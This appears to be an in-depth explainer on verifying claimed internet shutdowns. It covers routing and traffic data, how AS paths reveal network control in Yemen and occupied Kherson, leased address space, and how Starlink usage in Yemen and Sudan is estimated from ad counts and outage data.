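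This link may partly reflect how people label the events. IODA's staff relied partly on news reports to label outages as government-ordered, and Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says its data also rely on such reports and on personal accounts. An unexplained outage attracts more reporters and more suspicion on election day than on an ordinary day. Some shutdowns on ordinary days may therefore be counted among the "other" outages.

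The timing figures also largely reflect the habits of Myanmar, Syria and Iraq, which account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns (79 per cent). Many of these were nightly cuts or exam shutdowns. A government that cuts the internet once, in a panic, may leave a different pattern.

Bischof and colleagues propose four questions for an investigator. Is the country an autocracy? Did the outage coincide with an election, coup or protest? Did it start on the hour in local time? Did all three of IODA's signals drop together? They suggest using the answers to decide which outages to investigate first, and don't claim that the answers are conclusive. In *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues also announced plans to add a "Shutdown Indicator" to IODA.

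Iran's January shutdown meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because the country's IPv4 routes stayed up. In the older data, 99.5 per cent of shutdowns caused a visible drop in routes, so an indicator trained on that data could give a lower score to the kind of shutdown that Iran now uses.

Uganda's election shutdown in January 2026 fits the older pattern better. Eight days after the authorities called predictions of a shutdown false, the regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access at 18:00 local time on 13 January. Cloudflare's traffic figures dropped almost to zero at that time. Traffic also fell from about 72 to 1 gigabit per second at the domestic exchange point, where local networks hand traffic to one another. This suggests the cut affected the operators' own networks, since a block at the border would have left local traffic running.

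### Power cuts and damaged cables

A power cut can produce almost the same traffic curve as a shutdown. Ohlsen compared an outage caused by a power failure in Tanzania on 27 June 2026 with the government's election shutdown of October 2025. She found the data "nearly identical", so nobody could have told the two apart from the depth of the drop.

The timing of the recovery sometimes helps identify the cause. When the Czech Republic lost power in July 2025, the operator had almost fully restored the grid by 16:00 UTC, but internet traffic took until nearly 20:00 to return to normal because many homes were still without electricity. In Cuba, traffic fell by nearly 60 per cent almost as soon as the national grid collapsed on 10 September 2025. It returned to its expected level the next day, at about the time the energy ministry announced that the grid was working again. In both cases, Cloudflare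 could compare the traffic curve with times from the electricity sector, which is better evidence than the curve alone.

The speed of recovery does not prove whether a cut was deliberate. Traffic in the Republic of Congo quickly returned to its earlier level after a 60-hour election blackout in March 2026, but a repaired cable can restore service just as quickly. In Sudan, one operator came back slowly using a backup data centre, although the cut appears to have been deliberate.

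Damage to an undersea cable often slows connections without ending them, because networks move their traffic to longer routes. After cables broke in the Red Sea on 6 September 2025, the typical delay on du, an operator in the United Arab Emirates, rose from 30 to more than 60 milliseconds. Its typical download speed fell from 25 to as low as 9.8 megabits per second. Pakistan also had connection problems that day, and a fault that affects several countries at once is unlikely to be one government's doing.

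If several operators fail together, they may have received the same order, or they may share an upstream provider that has failed. Route data can show whether they share one. Nayatel, a provider in Pakistan, lost up to 57 per cent of its traffic in September 2025 when Transworld, one of its upstreams, failed. Nayatel's traffic fell less than Transworld's because Transworld carried only some of Nayatel's prefixes, and the others went through providers that were still working.

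In Angola, two operators that shared an upstream provider had outages at the same time on 19 July 2025. Between 13:45 and 16:45 local time, Unitel lost up to 95 per cent of its traffic and the smaller Connectis went offline completely. Unitel said road works had damaged fibre-optic links belonging to its partner, Angola Cables. But people were protesting over diesel prices that day, and local organisations said the government had ordered a shutdown.

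Cloudflare found that several Angolan networks had lost announced address space during the outage and that all of them used Angola Cables as an upstream, which it said lent "some credence" to Unitel's account. Cloudflare was right to be cautious, because a government order to Angola Cables would explain the pattern as well as a broken cable there would. The outage lasted three hours, and round durations are more common among shutdowns, though Cloudflare's times may be approximate.

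Repair records or photographs of the damaged fibre would be stronger evidence for Unitel's account. It would also help to know whether Angolan networks with a different upstream provider stayed online. If they failed at the same time, a fault at Angola Cables could not be the whole explanation.

The cause of some outages remains unknown. Iran's traffic fell by 80 per cent shortly after midnight local time on 6 July 2025. TIC reported a nationwide disruption to international connections, civil society groups suspected another shutdown, and according to a third account, the cause was a cyberattack. Cloudflare could not establish the cause.

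### Three outages in Yemen

YemenNet, the state operator now under Houthi control, carried almost all of Yemen's internet traffic in 2022. Simultaneous failures at competing operators are therefore little help as a clue in Yemen, though they were useful in Sudan. The table shows three YemenNet outages, each with a different explanation.

| Outage | Start and duration (local time) | What the data showed | Reported cause |
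|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | About 01:00 on 21 January; four days | Traffic near zero and routes gone | Air strike in Hudaydah |
| November 2023 | Early on a Friday; several hours | No traffic at YemenNet | Maintenance, according to the operator |
| August 2025 | 17:15 on 11 August; about 45 minutes | Sharp fall in traffic and partial loss of routes | Cyberattack |

In January 2022, internet traffic in Yemen dropped almost to zero between 00:30 and 01:00. Tomé (2022), in *Internet outage in Yemen amid airstrikes*, reports a burst of BGP messages at about 00:55, when YemenNet's routes disappeared. He notes that the routing data resembled those from recent outages in The Gambia and Kazakhstan. A cable fault had caused the Gambian outage, while Kazakhstan's government had cut the internet during unrest.

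The Yemeni outage looks like a shutdown by the clues in *Destination Unreachable*, because it started close to the hour, lasted for days and took down the routes. The evidence for an air strike came from news reports and images, which indicated that a strike had hit a telecommunications building in Hudaydah, the port where the FALCON undersea cable lands. NetBlocks (2022) considered it possible, but not certain, that the attackers had specifically targeted the telecommunications equipment.

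Whether the outage in Hudaydah counts as a shutdown depends on the definition. Access Now's definition covers such air strikes, while Bischof and colleagues use the term only for cuts that a government orders.

The cause of the November 2023 outage is the least certain of the three. VOA reported that NetBlocks and Cloudflare had both recorded the outage but neither had offered a cause. Yemen's Public Telecom Corporation later told a Houthi-controlled news agency that it was carrying out maintenance. The outage came early on a Friday, a sensible time for such work because many offices in the region are closed. But nobody had announced the work, and the outage stopped all traffic on a network with about 10 million users.

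The outage also came a day after a claimed Houthi attack on the Israeli port of Eilat. An attack or a deliberate shutdown is therefore conceivable, but the timing is not evidence of either. The company that operates FALCON did not answer VOA's questions. Its records could have ruled out a cable fault by showing that the cable was working. Without them, "maintenance, according to the operator" is the most that anyone can responsibly report.

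On 11 August 2025, the number of /24 blocks that YemenNet announced fell 41 per cent, from 870 to 510. Cloudflare attributes the outage to a cyberattack because the drop in traffic matched the reported time and length of an attack on YemenNet's ADSL equipment, which provides internet access over telephone lines. Traffic recovered by 18:00, but the number of announced blocks remained low for about another hour, so the missing blocks may have carried little traffic.

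The odd start time and short duration fit an attack better than a shutdown order, though a fault in YemenNet's own equipment could have produced the same data. Reports of an attack are the reason to favour that explanation over a fault. Cloudflare's published figures do not show who carried it out.

### NetBlocks and the problem of checking

Journalists often turn to NetBlocks first. Its owner, Alp Toker, started Turkey Blocks in 2015 to document internet restrictions in Turkey, and was already a regular media source when he expanded to other countries. NetBlocks posts short updates during outages and lets others reuse its graphs if they credit the company and do not alter them. During Iran's long shutdown, for example, a NetBlocks graph illustrated the radio report *Trump’s tactics in Iran and the longest intentional internet blackout ever* (Northam, Rezvani and Dixon, 2026).

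NetBlocks says it measures connectivity using "diffscans", which map a country's address space in real time. It then detects outages, classifies them and attributes each to a cause. On attribution, it says that deliberate outages "may have a distinct network pattern". In its statement on Yemen, the company does not describe this pattern or specify which addresses it scans, how often, or how many errors it makes.

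These omissions matter most for claims about cause. Tanzania's power cut and its election shutdown left almost the same trace, so a method that could tell such events apart would be valuable, but other researchers would need to see it tested. OONI's *Why Collaboration and Transparency is Key to Internet Measurement* argues that without public raw data and a transparent method, internet measurements are "no different to an anecdotal report". By this standard, outsiders cannot verify NetBlocks' claims from its own data.

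NetBlocks' public statements address only part of this criticism. The company stresses its independence and impartiality and says it combines its own data with data from others. Aceto and colleagues list the types of data as replies to probes, traffic figures, user tests and routing data. The range of sources is reasonable, but a reader still cannot tell which source produced a particular graph.

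The figures for Iran on 28 February show why this is a problem. NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4 per cent of its usual level. A day later, Whisper estimated 1 per cent, while Cloudflare's graph showed traffic below 0.1 per cent of its recent maximum. These figures need not conflict. If NetBlocks' figure came mainly from scanning addresses, it could have included routers and servers that still answered after almost everybody had lost access. But a headline reporting "4 per cent connectivity" in Iran would suggest that one person in 25 was online.

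Other data often support what NetBlocks reports. Its start time for the Yemeni outage in 2022 matches Cloudflare's. In January 2026, it reported, without publishing evidence, that Iran had restored access only to a list of approved services. OONI's tests later supported the claim, at least for WhatsApp. A post from NetBlocks is a good reason to look at IODA and Cloudflare Radar, but it should not be the only source for a claim that a government ordered a shutdown.

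### Checking a claimed shutdown

The following steps take perhaps half an hour with public data.

1. Write down the exact claim: which place, which networks, and from when until when. Convert all times to local time. In the data of Bischof and colleagues, the share of shutdowns that started on the hour rose from 47.3 to 74.2 per cent after this conversion.

2. Look for the drop in at least two kinds of data from different collectors, such as Cloudflare's traffic figures and IODA's probes. Two dashboards that both use IODA count as one source.

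3. Check an unrelated country for the same hours. If its graph drops too, the measuring system may have failed. IODA's staff make this check before they add an outage to their list.

4. Compare the signals to work out the method. If the routes are still up, do not conclude that the network is working.

5. Test the innocent explanations. Check the electricity company's announcements, look for delays in neighbouring countries and find out whether the affected networks share an upstream.

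6. Look for an order, an admission, a witness at the operator or a timetable that matches the outage. An election or a protest makes a shutdown more likely but cannot replace this evidence.

7. State the outage and its cause as two separate findings. For Angola, that would be: "Several networks lost service for three hours. The operator blames road works, and local groups blame the government."

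## Reading from routes who controls a network, with Yemen as the example

A route announcement lists the networks that have passed it on, so anyone can see from public route collectors which companies connect a network to the rest of the world. When territory changes hands in a war, those companies sometimes change too, as they did for local providers in the Ukrainian city of Kherson during the Russian occupation. In Yemen, the two sides run separate networks with different upstream providers.

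### How to read a path

Engineers call the list of networks the AS path. Each network adds its number on the left, so the number at the far right belongs to the origin, the network that first announced the addresses. The number just to its left usually belongs to the origin's upstream.

*Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* (Tomé and Belson, 2022) lists four paths to Khersontelecom (AS47598), a provider in Kherson also known as SkyNet. An outage hit the city on 30 April 2022, between the dates of the first and second paths.

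| Recorded in 2022 (UTC) | AS path | Upstream of Khersontelecom |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April, 11:23 | 12883 47598 | A Ukrainian provider |
| 1 May, 16:02 | 1299 12389 201776 47598 | Miranda-Media, Crimea |
| 4 May, 03:11 | 1273 12389 201776 47598 | Miranda-Media, Crimea |
| 4 May, 05:56 | 174 3326 3326 3326 47598 | Datagroup, Ukraine |

On 1 May, Khersontelecom announced its prefix to Miranda-Media (AS201776), the Crimean branch of Russia's state operator Rostelecom. Miranda passed the announcement to Rostelecom (AS12389), which passed it to the international carrier Arelion (AS1299). Data travels in the opposite direction to announcements, so traffic for Kherson that reached Arelion would have continued through Rostelecom and Miranda.

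The right-hand end of each path matters most here. The left-hand numbers differ partly because the four paths come from different peers. Operators sometimes repeat a number to make a path look longer, because routers generally choose shorter ones, so the repeated 3326 in the last path does not mean that traffic crosses Datagroup three times.

A single path shows only one of a network's upstreams, and Khersontelecom had at least three in Ukraine before the outage. An analyst has to compare paths from many peers to establish that a network has replaced its upstreams rather than added one.

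The path also describes only incoming traffic, but Cloudflare could check the other direction. Its data centres share the same addresses, and routing decides which one receives a request. Before 1 May, requests from Khersontelecom went to Kyiv and Frankfurt. From that date they went to Moscow, so traffic was leaving Kherson through Russia as well. They returned to Kyiv and Frankfurt at about 06:00 UTC on 4 May, minutes after the last path in the table.

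### Yemen's two networks

When Houthi forces took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in September 2014, they gained control of YemenNet and of TeleYemen, the company that handles the country's international connections. The two networks kept their numbers, AS30873 and AS12486, so nobody could have recognised the takeover from the right-hand end of an AS path.

The internationally recognised government moved to Aden, where it depended on a network that the Houthis ran. The Houthis had cut off Aden's internet access before, according to *Underlying Dimensions of Yemen’s Civil War*, an account of the situation in late 2018 by the security company Recorded Future. In June 2018 the government launched its own provider, AdenNet (AS204317). Groll (2018) reports in *The Other War in Yemen* that the United Arab Emirates paid for it and that the equipment was Chinese.

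Observers abroad could see the division in AdenNet's routes. In August 2018, CircleID quoted Madory, then at Oracle, saying that Yemen's internet was "being partitioned along the conflict’s battle lines". The table combines Recorded Future's list of upstreams with address counts from IPinfo's *ASNs in Yemen*.

| | YemenNet and TeleYemen | AdenNet |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Houthis in Sana'a | Government in Aden |
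| Upstreams, late 2018 | Reliance Globalcom, Cogent, Omantel, PCCW Global | Saudi Telecom |
| IPv4 addresses, August 2025 | 231,936 | 2,816 |

AdenNet's only upstream provider was from Saudi Arabia, which leads the military coalition on the government's side. Recorded Future thinks the Houthis' networks probably used other carriers to avoid Saudi Telecom's fibre. That is plausible, but the routes show only which carriers were used, and the networks could have chosen them for ordinary commercial reasons.

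AdenNet has about 1.2 per cent of the addresses in the table. Its share of users could be larger, since many customers can share one address, but the Houthi-run YemenNet still carried almost all of Yemen's traffic in 2022. A graph of national traffic has therefore mostly shown YemenNet's traffic, and AdenNet could fail completely without changing the graph much.

### The Falcon cable and the link to Djibouti

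On 9 January 2020, a break in the Falcon undersea cable showed how little an AS path reveals about the physical connection. ITWeb Africa's *African countries affected by FALCON undersea cable cut* (2020) reports that Falcon's owner, Global Cloud Xchange, located the damage off Suez, at the far end of the Red Sea from Yemen. The New Arab's *Yemen in Focus* reports that the owner blamed a large ship's anchor. The Houthi-run operators announced that Yemen had lost more than 80 per cent of its international capacity. According to The National, TeleYemen restored some connections through Oman's Omantel.

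Fourteen months earlier, Recorded Future had linked YemenNet's four upstreams to a different cable, AAE-1, which lands in government-held Aden. The scale of the 2020 outage suggests that most of the traffic was using Falcon. Inferring the cable from an AS path is risky because the path lists only companies, and a company can use several cables.

The outage also set off a dispute over a backup link through Djibouti. The Internet Society lists the episode as a national shutdown lasting 27 days. It says the government in Aden "allegedly ordered" the disconnection of a 10 GB link (presumably 10 gigabits per second), but it also says the government was reportedly considering cutting the cable. The only media report it cites is from one Yemeni outlet. The 27 days may just be how long the cable outage lasted.

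Archived routes might help settle the matter. If YemenNet used Djibouti Telecom as an upstream, cutting the link should have removed Djibouti Telecom's number from YemenNet's paths. But if the link was only a leased line to another carrier, the paths would never have included that number. A threat that nobody carried out would also leave no trace in the routes.

The allegation is at least physically plausible, because a cable from Djibouti lands in Aden. A government may control a building that YemenNet's traffic passes through without controlling YemenNet itself.

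### The division in 2025 and 2026

AdenNet has since gained a second upstream. In April 2026, IPinfo listed Saudi Telecom and Djibouti Telecom (AS30990) as its upstreams, and IPGeolocation's *ASN Lookup Tool* listed the same two in June. If one fails, AdenNet can in principle stay online through the other, though the paths don't show whether the remaining link could carry all its traffic.

AdenNet has not ended Aden's dependence on the Houthi-run network. By 2026 most mobile companies had stopped operating in the city, and the one still working, Yemen Mobile, gave very poor service, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *اليمن يُجري مسحاً ميدانياً لقطاع الاتصالات*. Yemen Mobile has an AS number, AS201051, but IPinfo listed it as inactive, with no addresses, in August 2025. IPinfo also lists no networks that reach the internet through AdenNet. Yemen Mobile's customers therefore probably use YemenNet's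 addresses, so a phone in the government's capital would count as part of the Houthi-run network.

Residents' complaints fit this reading. In November 2026, after outages at both AdenNet and Yemen Mobile, المنتصف نت's *انقطاعات متواصلة لخدمتي «عدن نت» و«يمن موبايل» بالتواهي* (2026) asked how long Aden would remain hostage to a network its enemy runs. The outlet is openly hostile to the Houthis, and its complaint does not explain why AdenNet failed too.

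A truce collapsed in July 2026 and fighting resumed. In October, people in the besieged city of Taiz lost service on networks run from Houthi territory. According to Infobae's *Gobierno yemení acusa a hutíes de cortar comunicaciones en Taiz* (2026), the government accused the Houthis of deliberately cutting the city off and said it was building independent networks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الحوثيون يلاحقون الاتصالات ويوسعون شبكات التجسس جنوب تعز* says the cause of the outage was unclear.

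Route data could barely test the accusation. Unchanged routes would not clear the Houthis, because YemenNet can disconnect Taiz inside its own network, and shelling or a power failure could also make routes disappear. Air strikes were hitting telecommunications sites that autumn as well. The Houthis said a strike in Hudaydah on 23 November had disrupted service for tens of thousands of people, but AFP could not verify this, according to CNA's *Yemen's Houthis say Saudi attack kills 17*.

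### Who made the switch in Kherson

Unlike in Yemen, where a new network appeared beside the old one, existing providers in Kherson kept their AS numbers and changed upstreams. Khersontelecom was the first to return, about 24 hours after the outage of 30 April 2022. A second provider, Brok-X, returned through Miranda on 2 May.

The head of Ukraine's state communications service said that the occupiers had connected Ukrainian users to the Russian network by switching fibre-optic lines. *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan* (Madory, 2022) quotes a different account, which Khersontelecom's owner posted on Facebook. He wrote that everything had failed and he had no choice but to turn on Miranda's circuit. Some residents thanked him, while others accused him of using "enemy internet". The network paths would be the same under either account. Both may be partly true, if the occupiers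 cut the Ukrainian lines and the owner then took the only connection left.

The second switch is better evidence of Russian control. Another outage hit the whole city on 30 May, and within a few days every network in Kherson was either offline or using Miranda. One provider might change upstreams because of price or a broken cable, but it is unlikely that competing providers would all lose their Ukrainian connections and choose the same Crimean company in one week for commercial reasons. Measurements from a server in Kyiv support the route data. Kentik's *Ukraine’s Wartime Internet from the Inside* reports that delays to Kherson rose at the beginning of June, as one would expect if traffic was detouring through Russia.

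Russian forces had held Kherson since the early days of the invasion, so the lasting switch came about three months after the occupation began. The switch took longer in Crimea because Rostelecom first had to lay a 46-kilometre cable across the Kerch Strait. Russia annexed the peninsula in March 2014, but Miranda's number did not appear in the global routing table until 17 July, four months later. It began carrying traffic for two local providers a week after that.

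Madory warns that routing Kherson's traffic through Moscow enabled the Russian government to monitor, intercept and block it. Routes can show that this was possible, but evidence of actual filtering or surveillance has to come from other sources. In Yemen, for example, Recorded Future used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find one web-filtering device on YemenNet, but could not identify any traffic passing through it.

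### Out-of-date registrations

Regional registries such as the RIPE NCC record which organisation holds each AS number and block of addresses. These records are updated through paperwork, which may be filed long after control of a network changes in a war. The government in Aden reportedly wanted to recover YemenNet's two AS numbers, but Recorded Future found no formal process under way in late 2018 and thought a transfer during the war very unlikely. The numbers are registered to Public Telecommunication Corporation, a state company, and the name doesn't show which side runs it.

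Smaller entries also go out of date. Hurricane Electric's *AS30873:AS YEMEN NET* reproduces a RIPE record that groups Yemen Mobile's number with YemenNet's. The record was last changed in August 2021, four years before IPinfo listed Yemen Mobile's number as inactive.

Sometimes a registration changes because of war. *Exodus of IPv4 from War-torn Ukraine* (Madory, 2025) describes an address block, used by a provider in Donetsk, whose registered country changed from Ukraine to Russia in July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion. The entry was gone by April 2024, and a search for its history now returns only a deletion notice. Anyone investigating control of a network should therefore save a dated copy of the record.

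### Ukrainian addresses on American networks

Addresses can also leave a country while its users stay connected. Madory found that Ukraine's 100 largest retail providers together announced 18.5 per cent less IPv4 space in May 2025 than in February 2022. The main network of Ukrtelecom, the former state monopoly, went from announcing 4,728 /24 blocks to 1,377. Someone who saw only that 71 per cent fall might mistake it for a disastrous outage.

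Ukrtelecom confirmed to Madory that it was leasing out addresses to raise money. He estimated that it was leasing out about 1,500 /24 blocks, which would earn at least $150,000 a month at the going rate of $100 to $150 per block. The new users announced the blocks through more than a hundred networks, including those of Amazon and AT&T.

Krebs on Security (2025) overstated the study's finding by saying that nearly a fifth of Ukraine's internet space had come under Russian control or gone to address brokers. The 18.5 per cent also includes addresses that nobody announces any more, which made up much of Ukrtelecom's decline.

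Some leased blocks went to residential proxy services, which let customers send traffic through addresses that look like ordinary home connections. These services wanted AT&T's AS number at the end of the path because it made their addresses look like those of AT&T's household customers. AT&T then required customers who brought their own addresses to announce them under their own AS numbers. Madory reports in *From Ukraine to the Cloud* that the Ukrainian blocks moved from AT&T to another American provider, Windstream, in late October 2025. The origin of a route may therefore be a poor guide to who is using the addresses.

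Something similar happened to Khersontelecom's addresses. The network disappeared from the routing table in November 2022, when Ukrainian forces retook the city. In April 2024 the prefix listed in the table of paths reappeared under the international carrier NTT. A year later Khersontelecom transferred all its addresses to a new owner, and they now host proxy services.

Leased addresses distort outage measurements if a geolocation database still places them in their old country. Suppose the database assigns 1,000 blocks to a country, but 150 of them are in use at American data centres. During a total blackout, 15 per cent of the country's listed blocks could still answer probes. Iran is exposed to this error too. The Iranian provider Pars Online has stopped announcing more than 1,000 /24 blocks since 2022. Hetzner, a German hosting company, now announces routes covering most of them, and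 its servers would stay online during a blackout in Iran.

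## Measuring the people who have moved to satellite internet

Satellite service lets people inside a country go online through a foreign company's network, which their government does not run and may have banned. This creates the opposite problem to leased addresses, which can make foreign servers look like part of a country's internet. The main satellite service in Yemen and Sudan is Starlink, owned by the American company SpaceX. *StarLoc* (Singla, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Starlink had more than 13.6 million users worldwide by late 2026.

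### One network for many countries

A Starlink dish in Khartoum sends data to a satellite. If that satellite has no ground station in view, it passes the data by laser through other satellites until it reaches one that does. The ground station forwards the data to one of only about 65 points of presence worldwide, the sites where Starlink's network connects to the rest of the internet. APNIC's *Geolocation and Starlink* (2025) reports that in September 2025, Sudan's Starlink addresses entered the internet through Mombasa, Kenya.

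Almost all Starlink customers belong to one autonomous system, AS14593, wherever they live. The AS path to a customer in Khartoum therefore ends in the same number as the path to one in Seattle, and observers can't use it to tell who controls the territory around the dish.

Starlink customers usually share public IPv4 addresses, and Starlink translates between private and public addresses at the point of presence. According to an undated reader comment under APNIC's article, signed "Geoff the creator", Starlink has nine /24 blocks for Yemen, while YemenNet normally announced 870. If the comment is right, a count of /24 blocks would put Starlink at about 1 per cent of Yemen's internet, however many people use it.

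Geolocation databases place Starlink customers in countries mainly by using a list that Starlink publishes. Each line gives a prefix, a country, a region and a city. Outside the United States, Canada and Australia, 213 of 221 countries and territories have a single city label for all their IPv6 customers, so a dish in Darfur can appear to be in Khartoum. The labels also change because Starlink has few IPv4 addresses and moves them around. Singla and colleagues counted 944 IPv4 relabellings between January 2024 and October 2026. Ships at sea have no label (Huston 2025, *The View from Above*), so their traffic counts towards some country on land.

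Outsiders can count Starlink terminals by scanning IPv6 addresses. Each customer's router has its own address, and most of the bits in that address follow a fixed pattern. In a typical /40 prefix only 16 bits vary, which leaves 65,536 addresses to test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this method to find 5.98 million active routers on 29 December 2025, about two-thirds of the number of subscribers Starlink reported. The figure comes from an update to their 2024 study, *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network*. The scan counts routers rather than people, and it relies on Starlink's list to assign each router to a country.

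### The failure of 24 July 2025

On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs its core network. Cloudflare saw traffic drop at around 19:15 UTC, which was 22:15 in Yemen and 21:15 in Sudan. It estimated that the disruption lasted about two and a half hours. Traffic from both countries fell by roughly 50 per cent.

IODA's probes registered the failure, but the routes barely changed. Madory reports in *The Starlink Outage and Its Impact on Community Gateways* that nearly all of Starlink's own routes stayed up while replies to probes fell. An observer with only routing data would have seen little sign that half of Yemen's traffic had disappeared.

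The failure works as a natural experiment, because it removed Starlink and left the local operators running. Let s be Starlink's usual share of a country's traffic at Cloudflare, r the fraction of Starlink's traffic that survived, and D the fall in the national total. If local traffic stayed the same, then:

D = s × (1 − r)

If no Starlink traffic survived the failure, r is zero and Starlink's share, s, equals the 50 per cent fall in traffic. But *Worldwide Outage Hits Starlink Users in Over 100 Countries* (Thitu, 2025) reports that NetBlocks put Starlink's remaining traffic at 16 per cent of its usual level. If that global figure also held in Yemen and Sudan, s would be 0.5 ÷ 0.84, or about 60 per cent. The share would be higher still if some customers switched to a local network during the failure, because their traffic would have hidden part of the loss.

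Starlink's direct share could instead look too large if a local operator depends on Starlink. Two routes from an operator in Kiribati vanished during the failure even though Starlink's number does not appear in their paths. Madory suspects that the operator was using Starlink through a reseller. The cases he describes are all on remote islands, but a hidden customer in Yemen or Sudan would have had the same effect.

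The experiment cannot be used to confirm where the users were. A ship in the Red Sea or a household in Saudi Arabia with a Starlink address labelled as Yemeni would have gone offline in the same minute and been counted in Yemen's loss.

A network's share of traffic can also differ from its share of users. Suppose a country has 100 internet users, and the 20 who use Starlink each generate four times as much traffic as each of the other 80. The two groups then produce equal traffic, so a Starlink failure halves the country's traffic but disconnects only a fifth of its users. Such a difference in traffic per user is likely in Yemen, where the average download speed was only about 6 megabits per second, according to the Internet Society's *Yemen*. Only about 18 per cent of the population used the internet.

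### Counting users with advertisements

For shares of people, most researchers turn to estimates from APNIC, which buys advertising space through Google. APNIC's *How we measure* (2024) explains the method. Whenever somebody's browser loads one of the ads, APNIC records the address, looks up its country and finds the network that announces it. It then divides the country's internet users among the networks:

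users of a network = internet users in the country × ads seen on that network ÷ ads seen in the country

The number of internet users comes from population and survey data, not from the ads. The method assumes that Google spreads the ads evenly over a country's users and that each user has only one provider. By 2025 the program was placing 35 million ads a day.

Over 60 days in the summer of 2025, APNIC recorded about 321,000 ads on Starlink in Yemen and 210,000 on all other networks there, which put Starlink's share at about 60 per cent, or 6.3 million people. That is more than the number of active Starlink routers that Wang and colleagues found worldwide that December. One router can serve many people, but Yemen would still have needed an implausibly large share of them.

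In July 2025 the Internet Society's country page gave almost the same figures as APNIC, with 60 per cent for Starlink, 32 per cent for the state operator that runs YemenNet and 8 per cent for AdenNet. Both sets probably come from the same data. The Starlink figure also happens to match the 60 per cent calculated from the July failure, but that was a share of traffic.

APNIC did not believe its own estimate and first suspected ships and roaming customers. It moved Starlink's users in Yemen and 19 other countries to an "unclassified" category. Two months later, APNIC Labs' *A Second Look at Starlink and Geolocation* offered a better explanation. Ads seen on YemenNet had fallen by 90 per cent in early May 2025, and on 30 June the Houthis announced that they had banned Google's ads on the network. APNIC's formula counts customers whose ads are blocked as if they had left, so every other network's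 estimated share grew.

A rough correction is to put the missing ads back. A 90 per cent fall leaves a tenth, so YemenNet's 32 becomes 320 and the total becomes 60 + 320 + 8 = 388. Starlink's share is then 60 ÷ 388, or about 15 per cent. AdenNet's share is 2.1 per cent, very close to its average of 2.03 per cent from January to April, before the ads disappeared. This gives the correction some support, because the ban did not apply to AdenNet. But Starlink's share is sensitive to the size of the fall, and would be 21 per cent if YemenNet's ads had fallen by 85 per cent.

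The ad counts also make ships an unlikely explanation. Before the ban, APNIC placed about 28,000 ads a day in a country with about 10 million internet users, or one for every 360 users. Starlink's 321,000 ads in 60 days average about 5,400 a day. At the same rate, that would correspond to nearly two million people. About 60 ships a day pass through the Suez Canal, and they carry far fewer people than that. Roaming customers in Saudi Arabia, where Starlink had no licence, are harder to rule out.

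APNIC Labs made its own correction by assuming that AdenNet still had about 2 per cent of Yemen's users, scaling Starlink by the same factor and assigning the remainder to YemenNet. If AdenNet's customers have been moving to Starlink, this overstates Starlink's share. It also makes the estimate depend on AdenNet's 600 or so ads a day. The random error of a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 600 is typically off by about 24, or 4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a count of 28,000. APNIC Labs also added random variation to AdenNet's assumed share, so the daily jumps in its corrected graph are not evidence that people changed providers.

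Small samples are a problem in other closed or poor countries too. In Eritrea, one ad represents about 1,000 users, according to a presentation by Giotsas (2024), so a few dozen extra ads can make it look as if a provider has tens of thousands of customers. Averaging over 60 days reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct for a ban on ads, and it blurs any change that lasts only a week.

The method works much better where ads are plentiful. In *What's in the Dataset?*, Salamatian, Ardi and colleagues compared APNIC's ad-based estimates with the records of a large company that delivers websites. The same network ranked largest in both sources in 93.9 per cent of cases, but the networks' shares of users agreed closely in only 51.2 per cent of countries. Errors were more likely where APNIC had few ads for each estimated user.

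In Myanmar, ads also dropped off at two of the largest providers, MPT and Telecom International Myanmar. APNIC Labs could not correct for this because about 100 networks there receive its ads, compared with four in Yemen.

Sudan provides a check on the Yemeni correction. APNIC put Starlink's share of Sudanese users at 19 per cent in September 2025, but the July failure also removed about half of Sudan's traffic. If both figures are right, the average Starlink user generated about four times as much traffic as the average local network user (81 ÷ 19 ≈ 4.3). With the corrected 15 per cent, the ratio for Yemen is between five and six. With the original 60 per cent, the average Starlink user in Yemen would have used less data than the average local network user, which is hard to believe because Starlink is faster.

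### Sudan's rise from zero

According to Mitchell, Starlink's share in Sudan rose from 0 per cent in April 2025 to 27 per cent in March 2026, making it the country's second-largest provider even though it was not legally available there.

The count of zero Starlink users in Sudan before April 2025 is almost certainly wrong. *Blast-Off* (Madory, 2025) compared saved copies of Starlink's list and found that Sudan first appeared on 18 April 2025, with IPv4 addresses previously labelled as Togo. But people in Sudan had already been using Starlink for at least a year. *Starlink on the ruins of Sudan's networks* (Geeska, 2026) cites a map, published by a Sudanese news platform in September 2024, that showed Starlink as the main source of internet access in Khartoum, Al-Jazirah and Darfur. Earlier statistics must have counted these users in other countries or missed them altogether.

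Some of the growth after April 2025 may therefore come from relabelling existing users. The rise in APNIC's figure from 19 per cent in September 2025 to 27 per cent the following March is better evidence of new users, because Sudan had its own label throughout that period. But a decline at the local operators would also raise Starlink's share, even if Starlink gained no customers.

When Sudan's April 2026 exam shutdowns began, Cloudflare's data showed traffic falling on all the local providers but continuing on Starlink. This was the reverse of the July failure, when Starlink went down and the local networks stayed up. If nobody switches networks, the traffic that remains in the two cases should add up to about 100 per cent of the normal total. A larger sum would suggest that people switched to whichever network still worked.

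Sudan had both internet cuts for exams and a Starlink outage in July 2025, little more than two weeks apart, so researchers could compare the two using Cloudflare's data. They would need a separate baseline for each, because the exam cuts came in the afternoon and the Starlink outage came in the evening.

### Who can get a connection

Starlink costs about $50 a month, or $600 a year. Huston compares this with Yemen's economic output of $752 per person, a level at which most households can't afford a private subscription. But if 30 people split the bill, each pays $20 a year. Starlink's terms allow customers on some plans to resell access as a Wi-Fi hotspot.

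In Sudan, people sell shared access to satellite internet. Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* reports prices of about $2.50 an hour in areas under the RSF, and up to $6 in some places. If 30 customers bring their phones to a café with one terminal, each measurement records something different.

| Measurement | What it registers |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's subscriber count | One subscription |
| IPv6 scan | One router |
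| APNIC's ads | Up to 30 users |
| Cloudflare's traffic figures | Requests from all 30 phones |
| IODA's route count | No change |

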